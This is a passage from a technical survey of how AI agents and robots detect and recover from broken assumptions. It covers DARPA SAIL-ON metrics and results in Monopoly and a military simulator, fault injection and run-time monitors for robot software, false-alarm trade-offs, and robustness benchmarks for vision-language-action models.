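Holder and colleagues concede that hiding the novelties makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results, although they consider the hiding essential.

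### Measuring detection and recovery

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the measures in detail. The first is the share of correctly detected trials. A trial *t* counts as correctly detected, written *c<sub>t</sub>* = 1, if the agent reports the change at least once after it happens and never before. Otherwise *c<sub>t</sub>* = 0. For a set of *N* trials,

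$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$$

The second is the detection delay. Let *n<sub>t</sub>* be the number of games the agent plays under the changed rules before it reports the change. The average covers only the correctly detected trials:

$$\text{Delay} = \frac{\sum_{t} c_t\, n_t}{\sum_{t} c_t}$$

Suppose the third die arrives in game 10 of each of four trials. The agent reports it in game 14 of the first trial and game 30 of the second, raises a false alarm in game 6 of the third, and reports nothing in the fourth. It has correctly detected the change in two of the four trials, so CDT is 50%. The delays are 4 and 20 games, averaging 12. An agent that recognised only the most obvious changes would have a shorter average delay, because the average excludes the changes it misses, so the two numbers should be read together.

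Ordinary accuracy would be a misleading measure of how well these agents detect changes. In Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds trials, one agent never detected one of the changes but still scored 0.16, because it was right that nothing had changed in the earlier games. Another agent correctly detected a different change in 54% of its trials and scored 0.14.

Novelty reaction performance, or NRP, measures recovery. Holder and colleagues define it as a simple ratio, where *P* stands for performance, such as the share of games won:

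$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}}$$

An agent that does as well after the change as the baseline agent did before it scores 1. Pinto and colleagues use the same name for a different formula:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}} + P_{\text{agent, after}}}$$

Here the same agent scores 0.5, so that score means full recovery under one formula and half the old performance under the other. Kejriwal and Thomas use the name NRP for a third quantity, the percentage change in the agent's win rate. Readers therefore can't interpret an NRP figure without knowing which definition was used.

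All three versions also mix the agent's skill with the difficulty of the change. If the new rules make winning nearly impossible, even a perfect agent scores badly, and if they make it easy, an agent that has learned nothing can look good. Pinto and colleagues' asymptotic version compares both agents after the change, over the last stretch of the trial (the last 10 of 100 games in their experiment):

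$$\text{ANRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, late}}}{P_{\text{baseline, late}} + P_{\text{agent, late}}}$$

An ANRP above 0.5 means that the agent ended up ahead of the baseline. Under one severe change in Angry Birds, an agent had an NRP of only 0.12 but an ANRP of 0.74. It scored nearly three times as much as the baseline agents, whose performance had suffered even more. Under a change that made the game easier, another agent had an NRP of 0.52 but an ANRP of 0.49, so it did no better than the baseline.

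These formulas measure only whether agents act "effectively", and DARPA's aim was that they also act "appropriately". The omission matters when the task involves missiles, but it does little harm in Monopoly, where any legal move is acceptable.

### The Monopoly results of 2021

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in one of the programme's Monopoly evaluations. The agent looks only one move ahead. For each possible move, it adds up the value of its property, the expected rent over the next few turns and over several laps of the board, and the prospect of completing a colour group. Rents, prices and dice odds are adjustable numbers in this sum, so when the agent detects that a rent has changed, it updates the number and keeps using the same method.

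An independent evaluator tested the agents in 100-game trials against three baseline opponents, with one hidden change per trial. Class changes add new kinds of things or actions. Attribute changes alter features such as rents, and representation changes rearrange the board.

| Change | Trials detected, agent (%) | Trials detected, best rival (%) | "Win-rate", agent (%) | "Win-rate", best rival (%) |
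|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
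| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent won 76.5% of its games before any change. Four equal players would win 25% each, so the agent was far better than its opponents at ordinary Monopoly.

The 28.9% for hard class changes is less clear. It appears in a column headed "Win-rate", but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call the same result novelty reaction performance in their text, which they define as the agent's win rate after the change divided by the baseline agent's win rate before it. If the column gave that ratio, and the baseline agent won a quarter of its games, the agent would have won only about 7% of games after hard class changes and about 18% after easy ones (71.1% in the table). It would then have lost more than two thirds of its wins after every change in the table, however mild. That is hard to believe of a reshuffled board, so the column more probably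 gives plain win rates. In that case, hard class changes took the agent from winning three games in four to little more than an equal player's share.

The 48% is the share of trials, not games, in which the agent reported the change after it arrived and had raised no false alarm earlier. In the other 52%, it either reported nothing or reported too soon. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not give separate win rates for detected and undetected trials, so we cannot tell from the table whether noticing the change helped the agent win. They say only that they ran multiple trials. If there were 25, which would fit both the agent's 48% and its best rival's 24%, the agent detected the change in 12 trials and the rival in 6, and chance could explain part of that gap.

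In other rows, detection and recovery seem to have little to do with each other. The agent missed most of the hard changes to the board's layout but won more games than before. It won far fewer after the hard class changes, even though it detected nearly half of them. This is probably because its method can adjust a number for every rent and every die but can't represent an entirely new kind of thing, so the agent could notice that something was wrong without being able to act on it. At least one other team's agent coped better, with 43.2%, although that team may not be the one that came second without novelty.

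These figures describe agents built for a single board game in 2021, so they are no guide to what newer systems can do.

### Evaluations after Monopoly

By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight levels in three domains, plus a military one. In the smart-home study, one of the later evaluations, Holder and colleagues gave OTACON 200 days of data per trial, based on recordings from real homes, and inserted a change between day 30 and day 50. They ran 90 trials for each of the eight levels. In one set, visitors came to stay; in another, the bedroom sensors stopped working; and in a third, the inhabitant pretended to go out for walks to satisfy a caregiver.

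OTACON keeps a statistical model of normal days and monitors whether new data become less probable under that model and stay that way. If they do and its performance has dropped, it discards the old data and retrains on what has come in since. It did better than a conventional method at all eight levels, and in some cases better than it had before the change. Part of this advantage may be unrelated to novelty, because the developers had tuned OTACON's classifier further than the conventional method's, and in some cases OTACON was ahead before anything changed.

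Holder and colleagues also found that harder changes tend to be easier to detect, because performance drops more sharply. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested an extreme case in Angry Birds, where every change was designed to make the old solution fail. Detection was trivial, since an agent only had to notice that its usual shot had failed. Adapting was harder, and some agents that were good at the normal tasks did much worse after a change. Human players did far better than any of the agents and usually adapted faster.

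In their retrospective, Holder and colleagues report that how well an agent reacts to a change does not depend directly on how accurately it detects the change, which is consistent with the Monopoly table. Some agents never adapted but were unaffected, because their method did not rely on what the testers had changed. In the last phase the agents also had to describe each change in terms of the eight levels, but this ability did not noticeably help them adapt. No one found a way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. Labels such as "easy" and "hard" are therefore the evaluators' judgement, and two teams' "hard" changes may have little in common.

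### A planning agent in a military simulator

In a 2024 study, Chao and colleagues gave a simulated bombing mission to HYDRA, an agent that had already played Angry Birds and Minecraft. Military aircraft must destroy an enemy radar station and avoid a surface-to-air missile launcher. HYDRA works from a written model of the world, which includes the range of the enemy's missiles and the number of hits the target can take.

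Before each battle, HYDRA uses the model to make a plan and predict how the battle will end. Afterwards it compares the prediction with the outcome and calculates an inconsistency score that gives heavy weight to unexpected aircraft losses. If the score passes a threshold, HYDRA tries out changes to the model, such as lengthening a missile's range by one map square, and keeps those that would have predicted the outcome better. It makes these repairs only between battles, and plans the next battle with the repaired model.

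A campaign had 20 battles, with a random change in a random battle. Chao and colleagues compared HYDRA with a baseline agent that was the same program without detection and repair. In the more realistic of their two simulators, they obtained these results after the change:

| Change | Target destroyed, baseline (%) | Target destroyed, HYDRA (%) | Aircraft survived, baseline (%) | Aircraft survived, HYDRA (%) |
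|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: something nobody may hit stands near the target | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent: enemy missiles fly farther | 0 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| Relation: the enemy withstands more hits | 0 | 64 | 100 | 93 |
| Environment: a zone of severe weather | 0 | 71 | 100 | 100 |

HYDRA did better than the baseline in nearly every comparison. It usually recovered from the bad weather and the tougher enemy. Against longer-range missiles, it saved most of its aircraft but destroyed the target in only 9% of battles. With the same change in the simpler simulator, it destroyed the target every time but lost half of its aircraft.

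HYDRA also did worse than the baseline before anything had changed, when the baseline destroyed the target every time. In the campaigns with longer-range missiles, HYDRA destroyed the target in only 78% of the battles before the change and raised false alarms in 22%. In those with the tougher enemy, the figures were 83% and 17%. Each pair adds up to 100%, which suggests that the false alarms and the failed attacks occurred in the same battles. Either HYDRA treated a chance miss as evidence of a change, or a needless repair spoiled the next attack. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet capture all of the simulator's randomness.

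HYDRA sometimes did the right thing for the wrong reason. In the simpler simulator, one change introduced advanced enemy jets, which shot down an aircraft. HYDRA wrongly concluded that the ground missiles had a longer range and chose a wider route, which also avoided the jets. That route might not work if the next set of jets patrolled it.

The separation between testers and developers was also weaker than in Monopoly. The 2024 study shares four of its seven authors with the 2023 catalogue of military changes, and people chose by hand which parts of the model HYDRA was allowed to repair. That short list includes weather zones, missile range, the enemy's resistance to hits, and whether something protected stands close to a target, and it closely matches the changes in the table. HYDRA did not know in advance which change would come or when, but its designers had directed it to the right parts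 of the model.

### When aborting is the right answer

In the first row of the table, the change puts a "no-fire entity", such as an embassy, so close to the target that a strike would hit both. Chao and colleagues state that aborting the mission is the only viable outcome, and HYDRA aborted nearly every time.

It had not worked this out alone. The designers had decided beforehand that HYDRA should prefer to abort when a no-fire entity stands near the target. And HYDRA learned that the entity was there from a news report after the battle, once it had destroyed it. The study gives 5% for battles after the change in which HYDRA destroyed the entity, against 100% for the baseline. A rate of 5% looks excellent as recovery. But the broken assumption was that nobody protected was near the target, and the agent found out by breaking the limit that the test was about. (Some of the other numbers in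 this row are puzzling. The baseline supposedly hit the entity in every battle without once destroying the target beside it, and the study also reports hits on the entity before the change.)

Scoring such an abort is a separate problem. Chadwick and colleagues had proposed a scale for Scenario Zero the year before. The agent gets 1 if it destroys the target without losing an aircraft, 0.5 if it leaves the target standing but loses no aircraft, and 0 if it fails and loses aircraft or exceeds the time limit.

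Giving half marks for turning back has an advantage over counting destroyed targets, since an agent that turns back scores higher than one that flies into the missiles. Half marks also make sense where a safe route exists. If the launcher's range has grown by 10 km and the jet could have flown around it, turning back leaves intact an ammunition store that a better agent would have destroyed. Full marks for every abort would reward an agent that never attacks.

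However, scoring an abort at 0.5 also sets a level of acceptable risk. If an attack has a probability *p* of a clean win and otherwise fails, its expected score is *p*. An abort always scores 0.5, so an agent that maximises its expected score attacks whenever *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, a hundred attacks bring 60 points and 40 failures on average, while a hundred aborts bring 50 points. A commander with crews on board would probably not accept those odds. In general, the agent attacks when its chance of success is higher than the score for an abort, so someone who wants a 90% chance before risking an aircraft has to score an abort at 0.9. Chadwick and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.5.

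The scale also omits some outcomes. Chao and colleagues describe battles in which one aircraft is shot down and the other destroys the target. This outcome has no score because it is neither a win without losses nor a failure to destroy the target.

Chadwick and colleagues also take a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the change and had good grounds to abort. The 2024 results show that this inference is unsafe. Under severe weather, the baseline agent lost no aircraft, destroyed no targets and detected nothing. If it stayed within the time limit, it would have scored 0.5 in every battle because it failed to reach its target.

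The embassy case is worse, because the scale counts only friendly casualties. An agent that destroys both the store and the embassy next to it meets the conditions for a 1 if every aircraft returns, while an agent that recognises the embassy and turns back gets 0.5. The table covers ten missions, five with a clear target that the jet can reach safely and five with an embassy beside the target. The last column shows an alternative scale that compares each action with the best one possible in that scene. On that scale, a correct abort scores 1, a needless abort 0.5, and hitting an embassy 0.

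| Agent | Clear targets | Targets beside an embassy | Points on the 2023 scale | Points against the best available action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only the clear targets | 5 wins | 5 aborts | 7.5 | 10 |
| Attacks everything | 5 wins | 5 embassies hit | 10 | 5 |
| Always aborts | 5 aborts | 5 aborts | 5 | 7.5 |

The agent that hits five embassies ranks first on the 2023 scale, and the programme's recovery formula would not correct this. If the baseline scored 1 before the change, a perfect abort gets an NRP of 0.5 on the simple ratio, which looks like half a recovery.

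The alternative scale puts the agents in a more sensible order, but someone has to decide before the test whether aborting is the best action in each scene. It also still adds up points, so an agent that hits one embassy in a hundred missions and does everything else correctly would score 99 out of 100. Testers who consider that unacceptable have to take strikes on protected buildings out of the average and set a separate limit for them.

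## Robot control software: injected faults and checks on assumptions

The SAIL-ON testers changed the world around an agent, but engineers can also break an assumption inside a robot by altering a message between two of its programs. A robot typically has separate programs for building a map, planning a path and driving the wheels, and these programs exchange messages many times a second. Each program is written on the assumption that the messages it receives make sense, for example that a speed is a number and that timestamps never go backwards.

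### Feeding a robot bad messages

Fault injection means putting an error into a running system on purpose to see how it responds. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) describe ASTAA, a fault-injection tool they built at Carnegie Mellon University. Over five years they used it on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, factory arms and unmanned vehicles for air, land and sea. Most were somewhere between a laboratory model and a working prototype.

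ASTAA sits between the components and passes many messages on unchanged. In the others it overwrites a value, following instructions such as "in every speed message between second 40 and second 42, replace the speed with this value". The engineers described the message types by hand, mostly from the documentation. The tool picked the times at random and took the values from a dictionary of inputs that often cause trouble, such as the largest number a computer can store. Part of this dictionary came from the group's earlier tests of operating systems. This method has an advantage over tests whose authors choose each break themselves, because nobody has to foresee a specific fault in a given robot.

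The tool works on live messages because a robot corrects each movement using sensor readings from the last one. A prepared stream of fake messages would soon stop matching what the robot was doing. Many faults also appear only in a particular state. One robotic vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with the limit without removing the minus sign. Of the 133 faults that Hutchison and colleagues could classify this way, 74 appeared only if the robot received normal messages before the bad value, after it, or both.

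During each run, the testers looked for crashes, freezes and violations of safety rules that define acceptable action whatever the input. For example, a robot must not move while its emergency stop is on, and its fans must not stay off for more than ten seconds while the motors run. A vehicle that breaks its speed limit near people can do far more harm than one whose software crashes and leaves it stationary.

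The published analysis covers only 11 projects, with more than 150 faults, because some owners did not allow publication. About 69% of the faults showed up as a crash or a freeze. That share would probably have been lower if every system had come with written safety rules, because testers without them could look for little else. In one system with such rules, 64% of the faults broke a rule without causing a crash or a freeze.

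Several kinds of fault recurred. One involves NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater than a number comes out false. One robot's software compared its current speed with a limit, and when the speed was NaN, the check never detected that the robot was too fast, so it kept accelerating. Another system froze when it received a very large angle. Its software brought angles into the normal range by repeatedly subtracting a full turn, but a computer stores very large numbers too coarsely for such a small subtraction to change them, so the loop never ended. In other cases, two parts of a message contradicted each other, such as when a grid's stated size did not match its height and width.

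Most of these faults were simple. In 42% of cases, one bad value in one field was enough to trigger the fault. Hutchison and colleagues judged that developers could have prevented 58 of the faults by checking each value on arrival, and 40 by checking values against one another. They thought 14 would have got past both kinds of check.

Testing with ASTAA showed that a robot arm would accept a joint angle far below zero, which could drive the arm into the robot's base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, but a few weeks later they triggered the fault by accident, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool at its tip.

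The study did not compare its method with ordinary testing, so it cannot show how many of these faults the developers would have found anyway. The recommended checks also stop only malformed or contradictory data. If interference shifts the patrol drone's reported position by 300 metres, the coordinates are still valid, so the checks would not stop them.

*Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) later reversed the procedure. The tester first finds a fault inside one component, then looks for an input at the system's outer edge that would trigger it. Katz and colleagues report that this is faster than traditional robustness testing and can find faults that traditional testing misses. It also gives developers less reason to dismiss an input as implausible, because the tester can show how it could reach the component.

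### A checker for each assumption

Testers inject faults before a robot goes into service, but once in service, the robot needs its own way to detect that an assumption no longer holds. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) propose that designers list what each part of the control software assumes and write a small run-time monitor, called an alignment checker, for each assumption. Their simulated navigation robot assumes, for example, that its camera shows colours correctly, that nothing else in the room moves, and that its wheels turn at the expected speed. Cao and colleagues also add a few progress checkers, which measure only how the task is going, such as the average speed so far.

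The robot uses the readings to predict when it will finish. In simplified notation,

$$\hat{T} = t + r\,\eta$$

where *t* is the time already spent, *r* is the time the plan still needs if every assumption holds, and *η* is a correction factor. To find *η*, the software searches the records of earlier runs for moments with similar checker readings and looks up how much longer than planned the robot then took.

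Suppose the robot has 300 seconds for a job, and after 60 seconds the plan has another 100 seconds to run. The three most similar moments in the records have factors of 1.2, 2 and 3. Multiplying the remaining 100 seconds by these factors gives finishing times of 180, 260 and 360 seconds. If the closest match counts for 50%, the next for 30% and the last for 20%, the predicted chance of finishing in time is 80%.

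In the navigation experiment, the simulated robot had to reach its charger in four mazes, within time limits of 60 to 300 seconds. Cao and colleagues ran 41 simulations per maze, adding noise or distortion to the camera image and making the wheels slow or prone to drift. They used two mazes to build the records and the other two to test the predictions. In every maze, the robot took longer when its checkers detected more violations per unit of time. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

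The other main experiment used a real robot arm, which had to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table within 300 seconds. The arm made 30 runs for the records and 30 for the test. In each set, ten runs had normal conditions, and in the other 20 the researchers altered camera settings such as brightness and hue. By the halfway point, the predictions separated successes from failures well in both this experiment and the mazes. The alignment checkers were especially useful early on, when there was little progress to measure.

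Cao and colleagues present accuracy as curves covering every possible threshold for predicting failure and do not recommend a threshold, so the method has no single false-alarm or miss rate. The test runs contained the same kinds of disturbance as the records, which makes prediction easier.

Some of their extra trials went beyond those disturbances. In one, the navigation robot's wheels began pulling to one side, well outside the recorded range, and it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations immediately, but the software kept predicting success for a long time because it had no earlier run to learn the consequences from.

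For the first minute of another trial, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects malfunctioned, so the prediction based on alignment checkers alone remained optimistic. The progress checkers detected the repeated failures, and predictions that included them turned pessimistic within 30 to 40 seconds. After the person stopped, the arm finished the job in less than 100 seconds, although the prediction based on progress alone was slow to recover. Using both kinds of checker compensates for some of the weaknesses of each.

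The checkers take a lot of work to write. The navigation robot's decision-making took about 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment took more than 2,700. Smaller sets of checkers also predicted well in that experiment, but a designer can't know in advance which checkers a new robot won't need.

Success in the block experiment meant only finishing on time, so the predictions do not cover whether the arm acts acceptably. The method also only makes predictions, so someone else has to decide what the robot should do when the predicted outcome is bad.

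### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme connected such checks to a fallback. DARPA (2017) announced it as a way to establish the safety of machines that contain learned components, such as a neural network that interprets camera images. Comparing accident rates with those of human drivers through road trials alone would take too long. In the bidders' briefing *Assured Autonomy*, programme manager Neema (2017) cites an estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

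The programme relies on what Neema calls conditional evidence, meaning evidence that holds only under stated conditions. Engineers might show that a network locates the centre of a runway to within a metre, provided the camera picture is clear and the lighting resembles that in the training pictures. These conditions are the assumption *A* in the formula by Li and colleagues. A run-time monitor checks the assumption and triggers the fallback when the assumption fails.

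As with the patrol drone's flight home by satellite navigation, the fallback must not depend on the assumption that failed. Braking to a stop doesn't require the network, but steering to the runway's edge might.

DARPA gave bidders illustrative targets for the end of the programme. The monitors were to use less than 10% of the system's normal computing resources, and an automatic safety argument was to handle 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence, up from 10 in the first phase.

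### An aircraft that had to stay on the runway

The first phase ended with demonstrations on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. In the aircraft demonstration, a small test plane from Boeing had to taxi along a centreline without a pilot steering it. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the software detected an obstacle during a live exercise and steered around it. When the camera picture was noisy or obscured, the software stopped the plane until it was safe to continue. DARPA gave no figures for these results, such as the number of runs or the error rates, and Neema said that the technology was not ready for real-world use.

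*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the monitoring that the aerospace company Collins designed for the taxiing problem. A neural network estimates from camera pictures how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means. One uses satellite navigation, another detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations. A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence. A separate monitor checks whether the camera pictures resemble the training data, which helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

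The fallback has more than one stage. While the aircraft is safely near the centreline, the network steers at normal speed. If the aircraft drifts too far from the centreline, or the software predicts that it would stop too far from it, the software commands the aircraft to slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Collins considered unnecessary stops on a runway a safety problem, so it did not want the aircraft to halt whenever there was doubt.

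To test the design, Collins deliberately used a badly trained network. It was trained only on pictures taken in the morning and run at four in the afternoon, which broke the assumption that the light would resemble that in the training pictures. The version with monitors slowed or halted the aircraft to keep it safe. It also intervened at noon with a network trained only on afternoon pictures. Cofer does not report how often the monitors failed to intervene or intervened without need.

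Since Collins knew it had built a bad network, the demonstration mainly tests whether the monitors and the fallback work when the network fails in the expected way. The monitors are also not fully independent, because the satellite-based monitor gets its starting position from the image-processing monitor, and the acceleration-based monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. An old line that workers had failed to remove could therefore cause errors in the image-processing monitor and, through it, in the other monitors.

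*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins later applied the same idea to collision avoidance in the air. A neural network and a conventional planner each generate a route around another aircraft, and a monitor predicts where each route would lead before choosing one. The trials included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. The choice depends on a prediction of the other aircraft's path, so it can be wrong if that aircraft turns unexpectedly.

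Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of a related design for drones flying over cities. The monitoring software runs separately from the autopilot, assesses risk during flight, and can carry out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot.

### The assumptions nobody wrote down

A monitor can check an assumption only if somebody has listed it and built a checker for it. Cao and colleagues listed the assumption that the navigation robot's camera was in the expected position but wrote no checker for it. They also wrote no checker for the calibration of the block-arranging robot's camera, because building one was too difficult.

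In another of their experiments, a robot in a simulated grid maze had no alignment checker for hitting walls. When the researchers added walls after the 15th move, a checker detected the new layout at once, and the predicted chance of success fell. The predicted chance recovered two moves later because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. From about move 29 the robot hit walls repeatedly, but the prediction based on alignment checkers did not reflect this until move 36.

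Designers can reduce the problem by monitoring the consequence instead of the cause. The taxiing monitors measure distance from the centreline, so they can trigger a halt whether the aircraft drifts because of bad light, a dirty lens or a fault nobody has thought of. But the warning comes later, because the aircraft must already be drifting or on course to drift. This approach also works only when the machine can measure the harm. The patrol drone has no comparable measurement to show that the car it has marked as hostile belongs to a family.

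Software can also search for failures that nobody has listed. HRL Laboratories used mathematical analysis to work out when the learned components of the military ground vehicle in DARPA's first phase might become unsafe, then confirmed those cases in simulation. Cofer reports that a similar analysis of Boeing's collision-avoidance network found a case in which the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. However, these searches cover only the quantities that somebody put into the mathematical model.

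Cofer also questions whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network itself. Distance from a centreline is simple to check, but a monitor that has to recognise civilians may need its own neural network, and engineers would then have to establish the conditions under which that network works.

### What false alarms cost

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 taxi runs, the network's position estimate is dangerously wrong in 100. The monitor's miss rate is the share of those 100 runs in which it does not stop the aircraft, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the other 9,900 in which it does. When engineers move the threshold at which the monitor responds, they usually lower one rate and raise the other. The table compares two invented threshold settings.

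| | Sensitive setting | Tolerant setting |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Dangerous errors caught | 90 | 70 |
| Dangerous errors missed | 10 | 30 |
| Needless stops | 495 | 99 |
| Share of stops that were justified | 15% | 41% |

The sensitive monitor sounds accurate, but about five of every six stops are needless because dangerous errors are rare. If *p* is the share of runs with a dangerous error, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of justified stops is

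$$\frac{(1-m)\,p}{(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.01, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, this gives 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%. An operator who sees so many needless stops may start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

Switching from the tolerant setting to the sensitive one prevents 20 misses but adds 396 needless stops. The switch is worthwhile if one miss is worse than about 20 needless stops. That is probably true on an empty taxiway, but on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, a needless stop can be as dangerous as the error the monitor is meant to catch. Slowing down before halting, as in the Collins design, makes each false alarm less harmful, so designers can use a more sensitive monitor.

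The rates also depend on how often the system checks and how many monitors it has. If each of DARPA's 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence needed its own monitor, and each monitor independently raised a false alarm in 0.1% of missions, at least one false alarm would occur in 63% of missions. That share would be lower if one cause tended to set off many monitors at once. A system that halted at every alarm would stop too often to be useful.

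One remedy is to learn from records of earlier runs which alarms matter. During one run of the block-arranging robot, the light in the room changed slightly and several checkers reported violations. The change did break the assumption about brightness, but similar runs in the records had gone well, so the software continued to predict success. The robot finished in just under a minute. However, a robot whose records contain only harmless violations may treat a dangerous one as harmless too.

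Designers can also fix the false-alarm rate in advance. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koutsoukos) uses conformal anomaly detection, which compares how unusual each new input is with a reserved set of normal inputs. If designers set the threshold so that 1% of the reserved inputs would trigger an alarm, then about 1% of normal inputs in service will too, as long as they come from the same conditions. The method does not guarantee a rate of missed failures, because designers cannot reserve examples of every possible failure.

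This makes published miss rates hard to trust. Suppose 10 of the 100 dangerous errors come from a cause that nobody listed and the monitor cannot detect. The sensitive monitor still catches 81 of the other 90 (90%), but it misses 19 errors in all instead of 10. Testers who inject only the listed faults will still measure a miss rate of 10%.

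## Learned robot controllers in altered scenes

Cao and colleagues could write checkers for their robots because people had written the control software and knew what each part relied on. For many newer robots, nobody can list what the controller relies on, because a single neural network turns camera images directly into movements.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and outputs the next few movements of a robot's arm and gripper, then repeats this with new images. Developers usually start with a model that already relates pictures to text and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering a robot through a task. The network learns to move as people did in scenes that looked similar, and it can pick up assumptions its developers never intended.

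### High scores from memorised positions

Most developers of these models report results on LIBERO, a set of 130 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. They usually test on 40 of the tasks, in four groups of ten, and recent models succeed in well over 90% of attempts.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores are weak evidence of understanding, because LIBERO tests a model on the tasks it trained on. The instruction, surroundings, objects and goal stay the same, and only the starting positions change, by too little for a person to notice.

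If a bottle of salad dressing stands within two centimetres of the same spot in all 50 demonstrations, a network could learn either to find the bottle or to send the gripper to that spot. Both strategies produce the same movements and get the same score, so nothing in the training favours finding the bottle.

Zhou and colleagues changed the scene and the instruction to test whether the model was using the instruction and looking for the bottle of dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movements as before. These examples don't give success rates, but they are hard to explain if the model was using the instruction and looking for the bottle.

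### What LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO changed

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how seven kinds of change affected ten models, four of which are versions of OpenVLA. The table shows the average results across all ten models.

| Change | What the testers did | Average success (%) | Drop (points) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.6 | – | 76.5–97.6 |
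| Camera | Moved or turned the outside camera | 28.5 | 62.1 | 0.3–66.4 |
| Starting pose | Changed the arm's initial joint angles | 30.5 | 60.1 | 4.1–50.3 |
| Image noise | Blurred or distorted the pictures | 50.8 | 39.8 | 12.2–79.4 |
| Object layout | Added clutter or moved the target | 60.9 | 29.7 | 31.6–77.1 |
| Lighting | Changed colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 61.0 | 29.6 | 4.4–91.6 |
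| Wording | Rephrased the instruction | 65.3 | 25.3 | 26.8–83.6 |
| Background | Changed the look of the room or table | 67.5 | 23.1 | 14.5–92.5 |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, but not all of them were. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or 15° to 75° around the scene. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped because it moves with the gripper and keeps the object in view. After camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with a wrist camera and in 16.8% without one.

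The figure for object layout averages two very different effects. Adding clutter hardly affected five of the models, but moving the target object sharply reduced success, as one would expect if the models had memorised its position.

Rewording the instructions may have caused only a small drop because the model largely ignores them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of ten tasks. They then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where it had been trained only to fetch the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup. A robot that ignores its instructions can pass any test that only rephrases them, so testers also need to change what the robot is asked to do.

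Testing one broken assumption at a time can understate the damage when several break together. If one change preserves 60% of a controller's successes, another preserves 80%, and the two act independently, together they should preserve 48%. When Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs per combination, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than expected from this kind of calculation.

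They turned the seven changes into a public benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. Zhou and colleagues built a similar benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, and used it to test OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. Changing the colour or size of the objects, or rephrasing the instruction, made little difference, and all three models had average success rates above 90%. When the positions of objects were swapped, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time and π0.5 succeeded in about 21% of attempts. When the goal was changed, all three had success rates of about zero.

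An error in the test software may partly explain the zero scores on changed goals. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that the usual test software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the goal changes. A robot can therefore receive the old instruction but be scored on the new one. In an independent re-run, π0.5's score on changed goals rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction. That result comes from an online discussion thread, and nobody has established which published scores the error affects.

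### The best results of 2026

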